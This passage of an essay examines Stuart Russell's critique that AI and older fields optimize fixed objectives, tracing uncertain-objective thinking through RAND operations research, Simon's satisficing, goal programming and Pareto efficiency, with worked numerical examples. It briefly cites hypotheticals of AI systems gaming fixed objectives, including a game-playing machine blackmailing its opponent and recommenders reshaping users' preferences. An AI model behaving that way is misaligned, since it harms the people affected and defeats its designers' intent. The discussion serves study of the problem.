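# Uncertain objectives in control theory, decision analysis and operations research before AI safety

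## The charge that whole fields assumed a fixed objective

An objective function is a formula that scores every outcome or course of action, and its users look for the action with the highest or lowest score. Control engineers use objective functions to design the systems that steer aircraft and run chemical plants. Operations researchers use them to plan logistics, production and military operations, and decision analysts use them to help people make individual hard choices. All of this work presupposes that somebody has decided what the formula should contain. Often nobody has, or the people who decided are unsure they got it right, and a literature on uncertain objectives has developed in response.

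Researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, encountered the same difficulty in their own work. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook, argues that people should not build machines to optimize an objective treated as complete and certain. This argument is the fixed-objective critique. Russell aims it at AI, but he adds that control theory, operations research, statistics and economics also assume a fixed objective. That is a historical claim, which can be tested against those fields' published work since about 1950.

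### Russell's standard model

In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers, Russell traces the problem to AI researchers' definition of machine intelligence, under which a machine counts as more intelligent the better its chosen actions are likely to serve the objectives it has. Machines have no objectives of their own, so people supply objectives for them to optimize. Russell calls this the standard model.

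He then describes the objectives used in the other fields. Control engineers minimize a cost function, which typically measures deviation from some desired behavior, in systems from jumbo jets to insulin pumps. Economists design policies and mechanisms to maximize the utility of individuals, the welfare of groups or the profit of corporations. Operations researchers maximize an expected sum of rewards over time. Statisticians minimize an expected loss, where the loss function assigns a penalty to each prediction error. On a slide from one of his lectures, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, machines in all five fields optimize "an exogenously specified objective", one that comes from outside the machine. Russell's earlier article *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* had described this connection between the fields without criticizing it, and counted utility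 theory among the ideas that AI had adopted and that linked it to the older disciplines.

Russell points out that the warning is older than his book. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had seen a checkers program learn to outplay its creator, wrote that people who cannot interfere effectively with a machine had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Russell argues, for several reasons, that people can almost never be sure of this outside games and puzzles.

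One reason is mathematical. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, observed that when a system controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, the optimizer will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about any of those variables, the solution may be very bad for them. Another reason is that nobody can list in advance every unintended move that needs forbidding. The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a game-playing machine whose sole objective is to win. It might blackmail its opponent, or bribe the audience to rustle while the opponent is thinking, even though nobody who set that objective meant to permit such moves.

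Russell's usual practical example is social media recommendation algorithms, which companies set to maximize the probability that a user clicks. He argues that an algorithm can raise this probability by changing the users, because people with more extreme political views click more predictably. He blames the result for grave political damage, a large causal claim that needs separate evidence. His argument about objectives requires only that the formula included clicks and omitted the users' state of mind.

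Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls the standard model "a mistake". He thinks it reasonable to define human intelligence as success in achieving one's own objectives, but not to deploy machines that pursue fixed objectives when those may well diverge from people's own. He keeps the standard model as a special case, valid where people can specify everything relevant within the machine's reach. Otherwise, how severely he judges it depends somewhat on his audience. He called it "simply bad engineering" in an engineering magazine (Russell, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*), while in a paper for economists he expected it to become "increasingly untenable" in real-world applications (Russell 2021, *The history and future of AI*).

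Russell's replacement rests on three principles, which Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, quotes in a summary of the book. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behavior. Russell and his colleagues formalize this as an assistance game, a model in which a person and a machine share one payoff that only the person knows. He argues that such a machine will ask permission, accept correction and let people switch it off.

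Russell also calls uncertainty about objectives "a surprisingly understudied topic", and he does not restrict the remark to AI. In the 1980s, he writes, AI researchers accepted that a machine cannot be certain about the state of the world or the effects of its actions, yet they still assumed perfect knowledge of the objective. That assumption was odd for a program that recommends medical treatments, for example, because the preferences of a given patient, family, doctor, insurer or taxpayer are not known at the outset.

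### A habit or a doctrine

People who discussed the book on blogs and forums doubted that anyone held the standard model as a position. A review on the blog Bayesian Investor, *Human Compatible* (2020), found no consensus of experts promoting it. The reviewer thought people used the model because it is a simple way to think about goals in the abstract, and that few of them defended it against Russell's criticism. The reviewer also disagreed with Russell that neglecting uncertainty about the objective was "a huge blind spot", arguing that including it would have made the AI of that time more complex with no clear benefit, so researchers were right to put it off.

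If researchers postponed the subject for a good reason, they still left it out, which is most of what Russell alleges. The other objection, that nobody defends the model, is harder to assess, because a practice can be standard without defenders. Search, planning and learning algorithms take a specification of the goal as an input, and a researcher who wants to show that a new algorithm is faster simply supplies one. Shah accepts the description on the grounds that the vast majority of research in AI and related fields assumes some definite, known specification. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that interviewed Russell for its podcast, called the standard model so obvious that it hardly seems like a design choice.

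If the standard model is a habit, manifestos are poor evidence for or against it, and the methods people used are better evidence. But a method can fix the objective even when its user is uncertain about it. An engineer may run a program with a fixed formula for the objective, dislike the result, and change the formula. Russell says the main difference between his model and the standard one is that information about preferences flows from people to the machine at "run-time", while the machine is working. Evidence that people revised their objectives between runs therefore answers the broad charge that the fields took the objective as given, but not the narrower charge that the objective was fixed in their machines.

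### Scores, weights and gambles

Take a county that will build one hospital and has three possible sites. The planners look at two attributes, that is, two measurable respects in which the outcomes differ: the average ambulance journey and the cost of construction. (The case and its figures are invented.)

| Site | Average journey (minutes) | Cost ($ million) | Score when a minute counts as $10 million |
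|---|---|---|---|
| Town center | 12 | 300 | 420 |
| Ring road | 16 | 220 | 380 |
| Valley | 20 | 200 | 400 |

To compare the sites the planners need an objective function, and the simplest is a weighted sum:

score = *w* × minutes + cost in millions of dollars,

where a lower score is better. The weight *w* sets how much one minute counts against money. At *w* = 10 the ring road wins. If a minute counts for more than $20 million the town center wins, and if it counts for less than $5 million the valley does. The measurements are the same in every case, so the choice of weight decides where the hospital goes.

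If the county cannot spend more than $250 million, that constraint rules out the town center, whatever the weight. AI textbooks call this a hard constraint. A soft constraint instead attaches a cost to each possible choice and forbids none of them. *Optimization*, a section of one such textbook, gives the example of scheduling deliveries with preferences about times. The objective function is typically the sum of the costs of all the soft constraints.

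The table assumes that the planners know what each site will bring. When they do not, the usual tool is expected utility. A utility function *u* attaches numbers to outcomes, and the expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU = *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + … + *pₙu*(*xₙ*).

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this an axiomatic basis in the 1940s. One of their axioms, transitivity, says that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another, monotonicity, says that when A and B are the only prizes, a person who prefers A chooses the lottery with the better chance of A. If a person's choices satisfy these and a few other axioms, they maximize the expected value of some utility function. The person need not calculate anything. The utilities describe the person's choices, and an observer has to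 infer them from those choices.

Decision analysts do this with a question called the standard gamble. Russell put one to his graduate students, though he does not use the name. You can have $10 million for certain, or a chance of $1 billion and otherwise nothing. How likely must the billion be before you would give up the certain ten million? The students' answer was around 50 percent. Since the zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, set *u*(nothing) = 0 and *u*($1 billion) = 1. Indifference at 50 percent then means

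*u*($10 million) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

The gamble pays $500 million on average, fifty times the certain sum, but the students valued the two equally. The question can also be about quantities other than money, such as travel time. The hospital planners could ask a board member to choose between an average journey of 16 minutes for certain and a gamble between averages of 12 and 20 minutes.

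The method requires the person to have consistent preferences before being asked. Russell imagines someone who prefers plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain, and pineapple to sausage. No utility function fits those choices, and a robot could satisfy only the consistent part, such as a preference for any pizza over none. He also notes that another common assumption, stationarity, rules out preferences that change over time. Under stationarity, if two futures begin with the same event and a person prefers one of them, the person still prefers it after the event has happened. Stationarity lets planners treat the utility of a sequence of events as a sum of rewards, but Russell says that rational agents need not satisfy it.

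### Five ways in which an objective can be uncertain

The hospital planners can be unsure of their objective for different reasons. Minutes and dollars may be a crude stand-in for what people want from a hospital. Residents want to survive heart attacks and difficult births, but the planners use average journey time because the ambulance service records it. If a computer designed the building using the same formula, the hospital would have no beds, because beds cost money and don't shorten anyone's journey. This is a simple example of Russell's point about omitted variables. Anyone could notice the missing beds and correct the formula, but a shortage of midwives ten years later is much harder to foresee.

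The objective may instead exist but be hidden. Suppose the chair of the hospital board has a settled view of what a minute is worth, but the analysts do not know it. They can ask her or look at what she approved in the past. For now, they think $4 million and $24 million are equally likely. Russell grants that if they can learn nothing more, they may average over the possible objectives and optimize the average. Here the average is $14 million, and the ring road is the best site. But at $4 million the valley is slightly better, and at $24 million the town center is better. A truthful answer from the chair would therefore change the decision, which is why Russell says that averaging is no longer valid when further evidence can arrive.

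A single person can also have conflicting objectives. The chair may be clear that she wants short journeys, low costs, quiet wards and a site that nurses can reach by bus, but no site is best on all four. The analysts cannot find out from her how much of one she would give up for another, because she has never decided. She still has to make that decision, and a weighted sum is only one way to do it.

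People may disagree about the objective. Valley families want the hospital near them, the treasurer wants it cheap, and a group of doctors thinks the county should build four clinics instead. Each might answer every standard gamble consistently. Measuring their preferences better would define the disagreement more exactly, but it would not settle how much each person's preferences should count or what problem the county is trying to solve. Russell lists several difficulties that arise when a machine's actions affect more than one person, including how to compare one person's preferences with another's and what to do about the preferences of evil people.

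Finally, the objective may not have formed yet. A surveyor might ask a resident how many extra minutes she would accept in return for a maternity ward, a question she may never have considered. She will give a number, but she may be making it up on the spot, and different wording might have produced another. An analyst who treats her number as a measurement of an existing preference has confused this case with that of a hidden objective. Her view may change again after years of living near the hospital. Russell discusses such change as "plasticity". He asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022 or the person of 2035, and warns that it might gradually mold people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

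Russell's proposal fits some of these cases better than others. His simplest assistance game deals with a hidden objective, since it assumes that the person knows the payoff and the machine does not. To support that assumption, Russell supposes that an adult who could watch two detailed films of possible future lives could say which she preferred, or that she was indifferent. He treats people who do not know their own preferences, and groups of people with different ones, as variations on the basic game, and changing preferences as an open research problem. The older fields may have been just as uneven. Operations researchers could have worried constantly about crude stand-ins while ignoring disputes, or control engineers could have studied hidden objectives without asking whether a preference had formed, so the record has to be checked for each of the five cases.

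## Choosing the wrong criterion: operations research at RAND, 1948 to 1960

Operations research began in the Second World War, when armed forces put scientists to work on their day-to-day operations. The Royal Air Force attached scientists to its main commands in 1940. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Question of What to Target* describes most of the problems they worked on as tactical or technical, such as how best to use searchlights, camouflage or radar.

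Wartime problems usually came with an obvious test of success. The economist Charles Hitch warned throughout the 1950s that later problems did not. In *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis*, Hitch (1955) recalled a typical wartime problem, choosing a formation for bombers attacking targets deep in Germany. Analysts could take the aircraft, bombs, targets and German defenses as given, which left at most sixteen cases to compare. The best formation was the one that lost the fewest bombers in destroying a given set of targets.

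Even so, wartime analysts sometimes chose the wrong test. The Naval Gazing blog post *OR in the Atlantic* describes an inquiry into anti-aircraft guns on merchant ships. The guns were expensive and brought down the attacking plane in only 4 percent of attacks, so they looked like a waste until the analysts realized that the guns' purpose was to get the ship across the Atlantic.

The US Army Air Forces set up Project RAND in December 1945 to keep scientists working on military problems in peacetime, and in 1948 it became an independent nonprofit corporation with Hitch as head of economics. Many of its early staff had done operations research during the war. *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* (Watts 2017), a history of how analysts choose their measures, points out that the problems they faced at RAND were much harder. Wartime analysts soon learned from combat whether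 their advice worked. RAND advised on weapons that the Air Force would have to keep for 10 to 15 years, and it had no combat results to reveal mistakes.

Almost nothing is fixed over such a period. Hitch listed ten interdependent variables in a bomber problem that he had already simplified heavily. If each variable can take two values, there are 1,024 cases to compare, and if each can take four, more than a million. No one knew whether there would be a war, what kind of war it would be, or what the bombers would be for. RAND's economists used the term "criterion problem" for the difficulty of choosing a test to compare the alternatives.

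### The bombing study of 1950

Edwin Paxson, a veteran of wartime operations research, led RAND's first large study of strategic bombing. He hoped to help found a mathematical science of warfare. His team assumed a fixed budget and a fixed quantity of fissile material, and looked for the combination of bombs and aircraft that would do the most damage in one opening atomic strike on the Soviet Union. They compared at least 400,000 combinations and finished the study in March 1950.

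Watts reports that the study ranked the combinations by three ratios: damage for a fixed cost, damage per pound of aircraft lost, and damage per aircrew lost. The first two favored a turboprop bomber weighing about 107,000 pounds, and the third favored one weighing about 170,000 pounds. The Air Force, which had already ordered 87 jet bombers and settled on the design of the B-52, rejected the advice to give up jets.

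General George Kenney, the fiercest critic, had the staff of the Air University write a detailed reply. They argued that the result depended on a small budget, and that jets would be more efficient with more money. They also objected that the study covered only a single strike, which left out the value of bombers that survived to fly again. They expected a study of several strikes to favor the jet.

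Watts thinks the Air Force was right, and cites the B-52's long service as evidence. His argument relies partly on hindsight. President Truman had proposed to hold defense spending to $14.3 billion for fiscal 1950, and Paxson's team could not have known that the Korean War would push the Defense Department's budget above $47 billion the following year. But the objection to the single strike holds at any budget, because it concerns what the Air Force wanted bombers for.

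In January 1951 six RAND analysts, including Hitch and Andrew Marshall, wrote an internal paper called *What Is the Best System?* It is the earliest statement of the criterion problem that Watts knows of. They argued that choosing the best weapon would require a "Social Utility function", which nobody had or knew how to derive. They also warned that maximizing the ratio of one physical output to one physical input normally selects an inefficient system, because returns diminish and other inputs are scarce too. In 1952 RAND's management gave up the goal of a mathematical science of war.

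A study of air bases shows how RAND's practice changed. The Air Force had asked where to put overseas bases for its bombers. Albert Wohlstetter, then a consultant, came to see that Soviet forces could attack the bases, and that the Air Force needed to know how to base and operate the whole force. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) examined the distances from each base to the targets, to the best entry points into enemy defenses, to the source of supplies, and to the places from which an enemy could attack it. It traced how these distances together affected costs and the losses in the air and on the ground.

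According to Watts, the team's underlying test was whether enough bombers would survive a surprise atomic attack to strike back. Bombers stationed overseas failed this test. Bombers that flew from the United States and refueled in the air were safer, but extending the B-47's radius from 1,750 to 5,200 nautical miles this way made the system cost ten times as much. The team recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using overseas bases only for refueling. A RAND colleague credited the study with saving a billion dollars in construction. Wohlstetter's team found a better criterion than Paxson's by thinking about the problem for longer, but they had no general method for choosing criteria that they could pass on.

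### From ends to criteria

Hitch (1953) took the complaint to the whole profession in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, published in the first volume of its American journal. He wrote that analysts usually "solved" the criterion problem by assuming "the first plausible payoff function which springs to mind". If several sprang to mind, they tried them all and compromised among the results, or let a commander compromise. Hitch thought that calculating with the wrong criterion meant answering the wrong question, and that operations research might prove "worse than useless" to its new clients in government and industry.

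Hitch's description of ordinary practice, published 66 years before *Human Compatible*, is very close to Russell's. His description supports Russell's claim that practitioners took objectives for granted, and it shows that a prominent insider considered this the main defect of their work.

Roland McKean, a colleague at RAND, expanded the argument in a lecture that April. *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (McKean, 1953) began with what a person, firm or government would ideally maximize: utility, profit or welfare. Analysts cannot calculate how each option would affect these, so they use a criterion, a practical test that they hope will favor the same options. A machinery firm choosing how to deliver parts to its customers would like to know how each method would affect its profits. Its researchers will probably look instead for the cheapest way to deliver within 48 hours.

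McKean gave three reasons why no study optimizes fully. First, analysts compare only some of the options. A study of how a firm should ship parts, for example, may leave out air freight. Second, they can allow for only a few of the events outside their control, and may not allow for the firm moving its factory. Third, their criterion is imperfect, since customers also care whether the parts arrive reliably and in good condition. He concluded that some partial optimizations may give worse results than flipping a coin.

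Delegation adds a further difficulty. Top managers cannot make every decision, so each department optimizes its own part by its own criterion, which is called suboptimization. A sales department may maximize sales per dollar of selling expense, and a foreman may minimize the number of rejected parts, but either practice may reduce the firm's profits. In government, where nobody can measure the equivalent of profit, an office may judge itself by letters written per typist.

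Departments also overlook their effects on one another. If the delivery department buys trucks, the factory may be able to move somewhere cheaper, and the trucks can carry advertising, but neither gain appears in the delivery department's accounts. McKean, following Hitch, compared this with a factory that burns soft coal and raises its neighbors' laundry bills. He held that a department should use the criterion that top executives would use if they had to examine its problem themselves.

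Hitch's best military example of a poor local criterion concerned fighter planes. The Air Force armed certain interceptors so that each had a 50 percent chance of destroying a bomber it intercepted, which seemed excellent by wartime standards. RAND's analysts looked at the cost of the whole defense and found that getting an interceptor into position to fire was so expensive that even the most lavish armament hardly changed the total. More armament would raise the chance of a kill by nearly half, while the extra weight would reduce the plane's performance by about 5 percent. Hitch therefore called it "obvious nonsense" to have economized on rockets.

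### The trouble with ratios

McKean said that an analyst should generally maximize gains minus costs, not the ratio of gains to costs. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose one plan destroys 10 targets for 1 unit of cost and another destroys 80 for 10 units. The first plan has the better ratio, with 10 targets per unit against 8. But if an enemy can keep fighting until it has lost 60 targets, only the second plan will stop it. Watts quotes a later example from McKean, in which the ratio favors a cheap, old bombing system that "might merely invite and lose a war inexpensively".

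The ratio is a good guide when the first plan can be bought eight times over, which would destroy 80 targets for only 8 units. Often it cannot, because the plan relies on a few old aircraft already in the hangar, or because the easiest targets come first and each later one costs more to destroy.

Subtracting costs from gains requires a common unit. If destroying a target is worth *v* units of cost, the plans are worth

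10*v* − 1 and 80*v* − 10.

The second is better when 70*v* is greater than 9, or *v* is above about 0.13. An analyst who uses the ratio never has to state *v*, which probably explains some of the ratio's appeal. But the choice still depends on *v*, just as the choice of hospital site depended on the value of a minute. Hitch admitted in 1955 that military analysts usually had no such number, because there was no accepted way to subtract lost aircrews from destroyed targets.

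The usual solution was to maximize the damage for a given budget or minimize the cost of a given amount of damage. Paxson's team took this approach when they fixed the money and the fissile material. It stops the scale of the plan from drifting, but somebody still has to choose the budget or the amount of damage, and the Air University staff attacked that choice.

### When local decisions add up

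Hitch turned to economics. *Combat Problems, Weapon Systems, and the Theory of Allocation*, which followed his paper in the same journal, quotes him explaining that economic theory was the only discipline he knew that had tried to explore criteria and the relation between higher and lower levels. Economists had studied how a market can coordinate people who each pursue their own interests, and an army or a firm might copy that arrangement.

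Marshall's *A Mathematical Note on Sub-Optimization* (1953), printed directly after Hitch's paper, proves, for a simple case, the theorem behind a "Golden Rule" for allocating scarce resources. It refers readers to the economist Kenneth Arrow for a more general one. Theorems of this kind rest on prices, and a small invented example shows how they work.

Two workshops share 10 hours a day on one machine. Workshop A gains 24*a* − *a*² from *a* hours, and workshop B gains 12*b* − *b*² from *b* hours. If the machine is free, A would use 12 hours and B would use 6, for a total of 18. If headquarters charges each workshop 8 per hour, A maximizes 24*a* − *a*² − 8*a* and takes 8 hours, while B maximizes 12*b* − *b*² − 8*b* and takes 2. Together they use the 10 available hours, and their gains before the charge are 128 + 20 = 148, compared with 130 from an equal split.

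No other division of the 10 hours gives a larger total gain. At the price of 8, each workshop has chosen the hours that give it the largest gain net of the charge, so no other division can raise any workshop's net gain. The total charge for 10 hours is the same however the workshops divide them, so the total gain before the charge cannot be higher either.

The result depends on three conditions. First, one workshop's choice must not affect the other's gains, a condition that unpriced spillovers like McKean's delivery trucks violate. Second, there must be a price at which demand matches supply. Diminishing returns help to ensure this, but such a price may not exist if a workshop needs the machine all day or not at all. Third, the gains must be in the same unit.

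McKean described a real version of the scheme, in which the Navy had begun to sell clothing, printing and sea transport to military units that used to requisition them for free. He expected this to work for uniforms, because soldiers who buy their clothes from an allowance will look after them. But if they had to buy rifles and hand grenades from the same allowance, their choices might serve the Defense Department poorly.

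The condition about units is the hardest for a military organization to meet. Suppose that A's work sinks submarines and B's protects merchant ships, and that headquarters decides to count each unit of B's output three times. The right price rises from 8 to 12, and the best division becomes 6 hours for A and 4 for B. The theorem holds with either weight, so headquarters can use it to make the workshops serve an overall objective but must choose that objective itself.

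### Who decides what counts

In May 1956 the mathematician Bernard Koopman gave an address to the Operations Research Society of America on the fallacies of its field. Hitch (1956), in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, agreed that the most common ones arose in choosing criteria. He blamed the lack of a theory and, even more, a lack of interest in developing one. He wrote that researchers avoided the subject because value judgments were "not science", and filled their journals with computing techniques and case studies that chose their criteria casually. Yet in his experience the results were far more sensitive to the criterion than to the mathematical model.

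Hitch took up two of Koopman's names for bad procedure. "Mechanitis" is putting machines to work as a substitute for hard thinking. A researcher with mechanitis lists every criterion that occurs to him, has the computer optimize for each, and then takes a kind of majority vote. "Authorititis" is letting the customer choose the criterion, which Hitch thought no self-respecting scientist should do. His objection matters for Russell's charge that these fields optimize an objective somebody hands to them from outside.

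He then criticized one of Koopman's own examples, a screen of warships protecting a convoy. The suggested criterion was the probability of stopping enemy submarines from getting through. Hitch replied that the surest way to stop them is to keep every ship in harbor. If the analyst forbids that, the answer becomes a very dense screen, which leaves too few warships to protect other convoys. The criterion ignores the screen's purpose, which is to move shipping across the Atlantic, so it needs one constraint after another to prevent absurd results. Hitch told researchers to beware of any such criterion. The objective of Russell's game-playing machine has the same defect, because the machine wins by blackmail unless somebody thinks to forbid it.

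Hitch could appeal to a higher purpose in the convoy problem, but not at the top of the organization. He had written in 1955 that there was no clear, usable statement of national objectives or even of Air Force objectives, and that eight years at RAND had produced mostly "negative rules" about which criteria to avoid. Where decision-makers differed in their ultimate values, the analyst could only tell them that system X suited one aim and system Y another. This advice fits poorly with his attack on authorititis a year later, since it leaves the choice of aim to the customer.

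A RAND outline, *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, described the Air Force's stated objectives for the B-36 bomber as multiple, rapidly changing and partly conflicting, and observed that "one man's means is another man's objective". Hitch (1960), in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, likewise saw no essential difference between means and ends, so he concluded that analysts had to help clarify objectives at high levels as well as low ones, without "false hopes for authoritarian or external solutions".

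Choosing a criterion was difficult in business too. Hitch and McKean (1960), in *What Can Managerial Economics Contribute to Economic Theory?*, asked whether a firm maximizes profit by choosing a policy that could bring anything from a gain of $1 million to a loss of $500,000, or one that almost certainly brings $250,000. The goal of maximizing profit does not determine the choice, because it leaves out the firm's attitude to risk. They added that many firms settle for a satisfactory result rather than maximizing, a practice the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. In government, an agency's incentives often favored decisions that were wrong for the nation.

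Hitch (1960), in *Uncertainties in Operations Research*, complained of "altogether too much obsession with optimizing". He was concerned mainly with uncertainty about the world. If an analyst makes ten independent best guesses, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 0.6 percent. But he also showed how a bad objective becomes apparent when outcomes are uncertain. If weapons are judged by the expected number of targets destroyed, one that destroys the enemy twice over half the time and otherwise fails is as good as one that is certain to destroy him once. A utility function would distinguish between them, but Hitch thought analysts rarely had a generally acceptable way to measure utilities.

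He advised analysts to spend less effort choosing between flawed options and more effort designing better ones. If system A does well in one likely future and badly in another, and system B does the reverse, the analyst should try to invent a system C that does reasonably well in both. If nobody knows which of two missile guidance techniques will turn out better, the Air Force should keep developing both until it knows more.

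The same approach can deal with an uncertain objective. Hitch had proposed it in his reply to Koopman, for warships that must both hunt submarines and protect convoys. If the analyst could not reduce the two aims to a common measure, Hitch argued, he should look for a formation that was nearly the best for both. With such a formation, nobody has to decide how to weight the aims. There may, however, be no system C. In that case, Hitch had said in 1955, the analyst works out what it would cost to insure against catastrophe, for example by buying some very long-range aircraft in case overseas bases are unavailable, and the Air Force decides whether to pay.

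## Targets in place of a maximum: satisficing, goal programming and Pareto efficiency, 1951 to the 1970s

Others shared Hitch's view that analysts were obsessed with optimizing. From 1951 onward, economists, mathematicians and engineers worked out three ways to choose without maximizing one overall score. In satisficing, a person sets a standard and takes the first option that meets it. In goal programming, a planner sets a target for each goal and looks for the plan that comes closest to all of them. Under Pareto efficiency, an analyst keeps the goals separate and discards an option only when another is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one.

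### Stopping at good enough

Herbert Simon developed the idea of a standard for satisfactory outcomes in discussions in the summer of 1952, and wrote the first draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) as a consultant to RAND. The paper begins with the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows his options, has stable preferences and can calculate which option he would like best. Simon saw no evidence that people make this calculation when a choice is at all complex. In his model, a person has an aspiration level that separates satisfactory outcomes from unsatisfactory ones. The person examines options one by one and takes the first that reaches that level.

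Simon's example is an owner selling a house, who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Any seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but this standard counts both offers as equally satisfactory. Simon replied that offers may arrive one at a time, and that the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so the $25,000 offer may not yet be an option when the seller decides on the $16,000.

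An appendix derives the best aspiration level for a seller who knows how likely each offer is. On any day, she should hold out for the price she can expect to get by waiting. Suppose, with invented figures, that she receives one offer a day, that every sum between $10,000 and $20,000 is equally likely, and that she must sell by Friday. On Friday she takes whatever comes, on average $15,000, so on Thursday she should accept anything above $15,000. Half of Thursday's offers will be above it, with an average of $17,500. Her expected price on Thursday morning is therefore

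0.5 × 17,500 + 0.5 × 15,000 = $16,250,

and she should hold out for that on Wednesday. Most sellers lack the information for this calculation. Simon thought that they start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust.

Simon suggested that aspirations rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. Falling aspirations make the search likely to end, though a more persistent person may look for new options instead. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one choice could bring either a very large profit or ruin, and found that they tried to invent safer alternatives that the problem did not allow. Hitch later advised analysts to invent alternatives too, telling them to design a new system, C.

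Simon's name for this behavior was satisficing, a Northumbrian word that, as González-Pachón and Romero (2010), in *Goal Programming*, explain, merges "satisfying" and "sufficing".

Most of Simon's argument concerns the limits of calculation and knowledge, and takes the goal as given. The house seller always prefers more money, and the chess player wants to win. Simon estimated that sixteen moves from a middle-game position allow about 10²⁴ lines of play, and that a player who looks only for clearly won positions needs to examine fewer than 100. A faster computer would reduce the need for such shortcuts, but it would not resolve uncertainty about the goal.

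Two passages do concern the goal. In the first, Simon considered someone comparing jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige, with no common unit. He gave each its own aspiration level and counted a job as satisfactory if it reached them all, so the person never has to weigh salary against climate. He proposed this because he held that people do not in general have a set of weights for such comparisons, not merely to save effort. In a later description of the 1956 companion paper, quoted by Collins (2012) in *Simon’s Models of My Life*, Simon said that simple choice mechanisms could keep an organism alive in an uncertain environment where it had to meet "several incommensurable needs".

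In the other passage, near the end of the 1955 paper, Simon wrote that an organism "doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese". Part of the benefit of trying something may therefore be learning about one's own pay-offs. This is uncertainty about the objective in Russell's sense, but Simon mentioned it as a complication and did not build it into his model.

### Goal programs

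Goal programming began with a problem about executive pay. In 1955 Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Robert Ferguson wanted a salary formula for a division of General Electric. The formula had to fit existing salaries while meeting conditions set in advance, such as the signs of certain coefficients, and standard statistical methods could not impose those conditions. They sought the formula that minimized the sum of absolute deviations from the data. To find it by linear programming, which optimizes a weighted sum subject to linear constraints, they split each deviation into an amount under and an amount over.

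The same device works for a manager's targets. For each goal *i*, the analyst writes

*fᵢ*(*x*) + underᵢ − overᵢ = targetᵢ,

where *x* is the plan and *fᵢ*(*x*) is its result on that goal. Neither deviation can be negative. If the target for profit is 120 and a plan earns 100, then under is 20 and over is 0. The analyst decides which deviations are unwanted, gives each a weight, and minimizes the weighted total.

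Charnes and Cooper introduced the name "goal programming" in a 1961 book, with an example about loading machines. The machines could make at most six units in total, but the required output was at least eight. An ordinary linear program for this problem has no solution. If the analyst instead treats the machine limits as constraints and the output requirements as goals, the program returns a plan that falls two units short.

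The weights and units can decide the answer when goals conflict. Suppose that a factory making *x* units of output earns a profit of 3*x* and emits *x* units of pollution. Its managers want a profit of at least 120, which requires *x* = 40, and pollution of at most 30. For any *x* between 30 and 40, the total of the two raw deviations is

(120 − 3*x*) + (*x* − 30) = 90 − 2*x*.

This falls as *x* rises, so equal weights on raw deviations give *x* = 40. If the analyst divides each deviation by its target, to measure it as a fraction, the total becomes

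(120 − 3*x*)/120 + (*x* − 30)/30 = *x*/120.

This rises with *x*, so the best plan is now *x* = 30. In both cases the managers would say they had weighted the goals equally.

González-Pachón and Romero recommend some scaling of this kind, because adding raw deviations can mean adding kilos of potatoes to pints of beer, and because goals with large targets can otherwise dominate the total. But using percentages also involves a value judgment. With these targets, percentages make one unit of pollution count as much as four units of profit. An extra unit of output brings only three units of profit per unit of pollution, so the factory stops at 30. With these two formulas, percentage scaling favors the pollution limit over the profit target whenever the two conflict, whatever positive values the managers choose for them.

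Analysts also developed other ways to combine the deviations. One minimizes the largest deviation, which spreads the deviation evenly across the goals. Another ranks the goals strictly, or lexicographically, and uses a lower-ranked goal only to choose between solutions that tie on every higher-ranked one.

| Rule | Output *x* | Profit | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, raw deviations | 40 | 120 | 40 |
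| Equal weights, percentage deviations | 30 | 90 | 30 |
| Smallest possible largest percentage deviation | 34.3 | 102.9 | 34.3 |
| Profit ranked first | 40 | 120 | 40 |
| Pollution ranked first | 30 | 90 | 30 |

Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *Goal Programming and Multiple Objective Optimizations*, called their method a "work horse" rather than a thoroughbred that needs skilled attendants. Engineers had used it in the early 1960s to place antennas for the Apollo moon program, and the Navy was using it to plan its civilian workforce. Coast Guard officials had to decide what percentage of oil transfers between ships and shore to monitor. For this problem, Charnes, Cooper and their colleagues replaced the single target with an interval, treating anything from 20 to 40 percent as equally good.

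The penalty outside that interval reflected both the officials' preferences and how far they trusted the assumed relation between monitoring and spills. Anyone who later learned more about spills would have had trouble separating the two in the curve.

### Keeping the objectives apart

An option is Pareto efficient when no other option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Pascual-Acosta (1999) traces the concept to the economist Vilfredo Pareto in 1896, and dates serious work on finding efficient solutions from 1951. That year, Kuhn and Tucker's *Nonlinear Programming* posed the "vector maximum problem" of finding an efficient plan. The vector is a list of numbers, one for each objective.

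They illustrated it with two objectives, *x* and 2*x* − *x*², both to be made as large as possible. The second is highest at *x* = 1. Beyond that point the first keeps rising while the second falls, so every *x* of 1 or more is efficient. Now give the objectives positive weights *v*₁ and *v*₂ and maximize the weighted sum

*v*₁*x* + *v*₂(2*x* − *x*²).

The maximum is at *x* = 1 + *v*₁/(2*v*₂). If the weights are equal, *x* is 1.5, and if the first is four times the second, *x* is 3. Every efficient plan above 1 is the best plan for some pair of weights.

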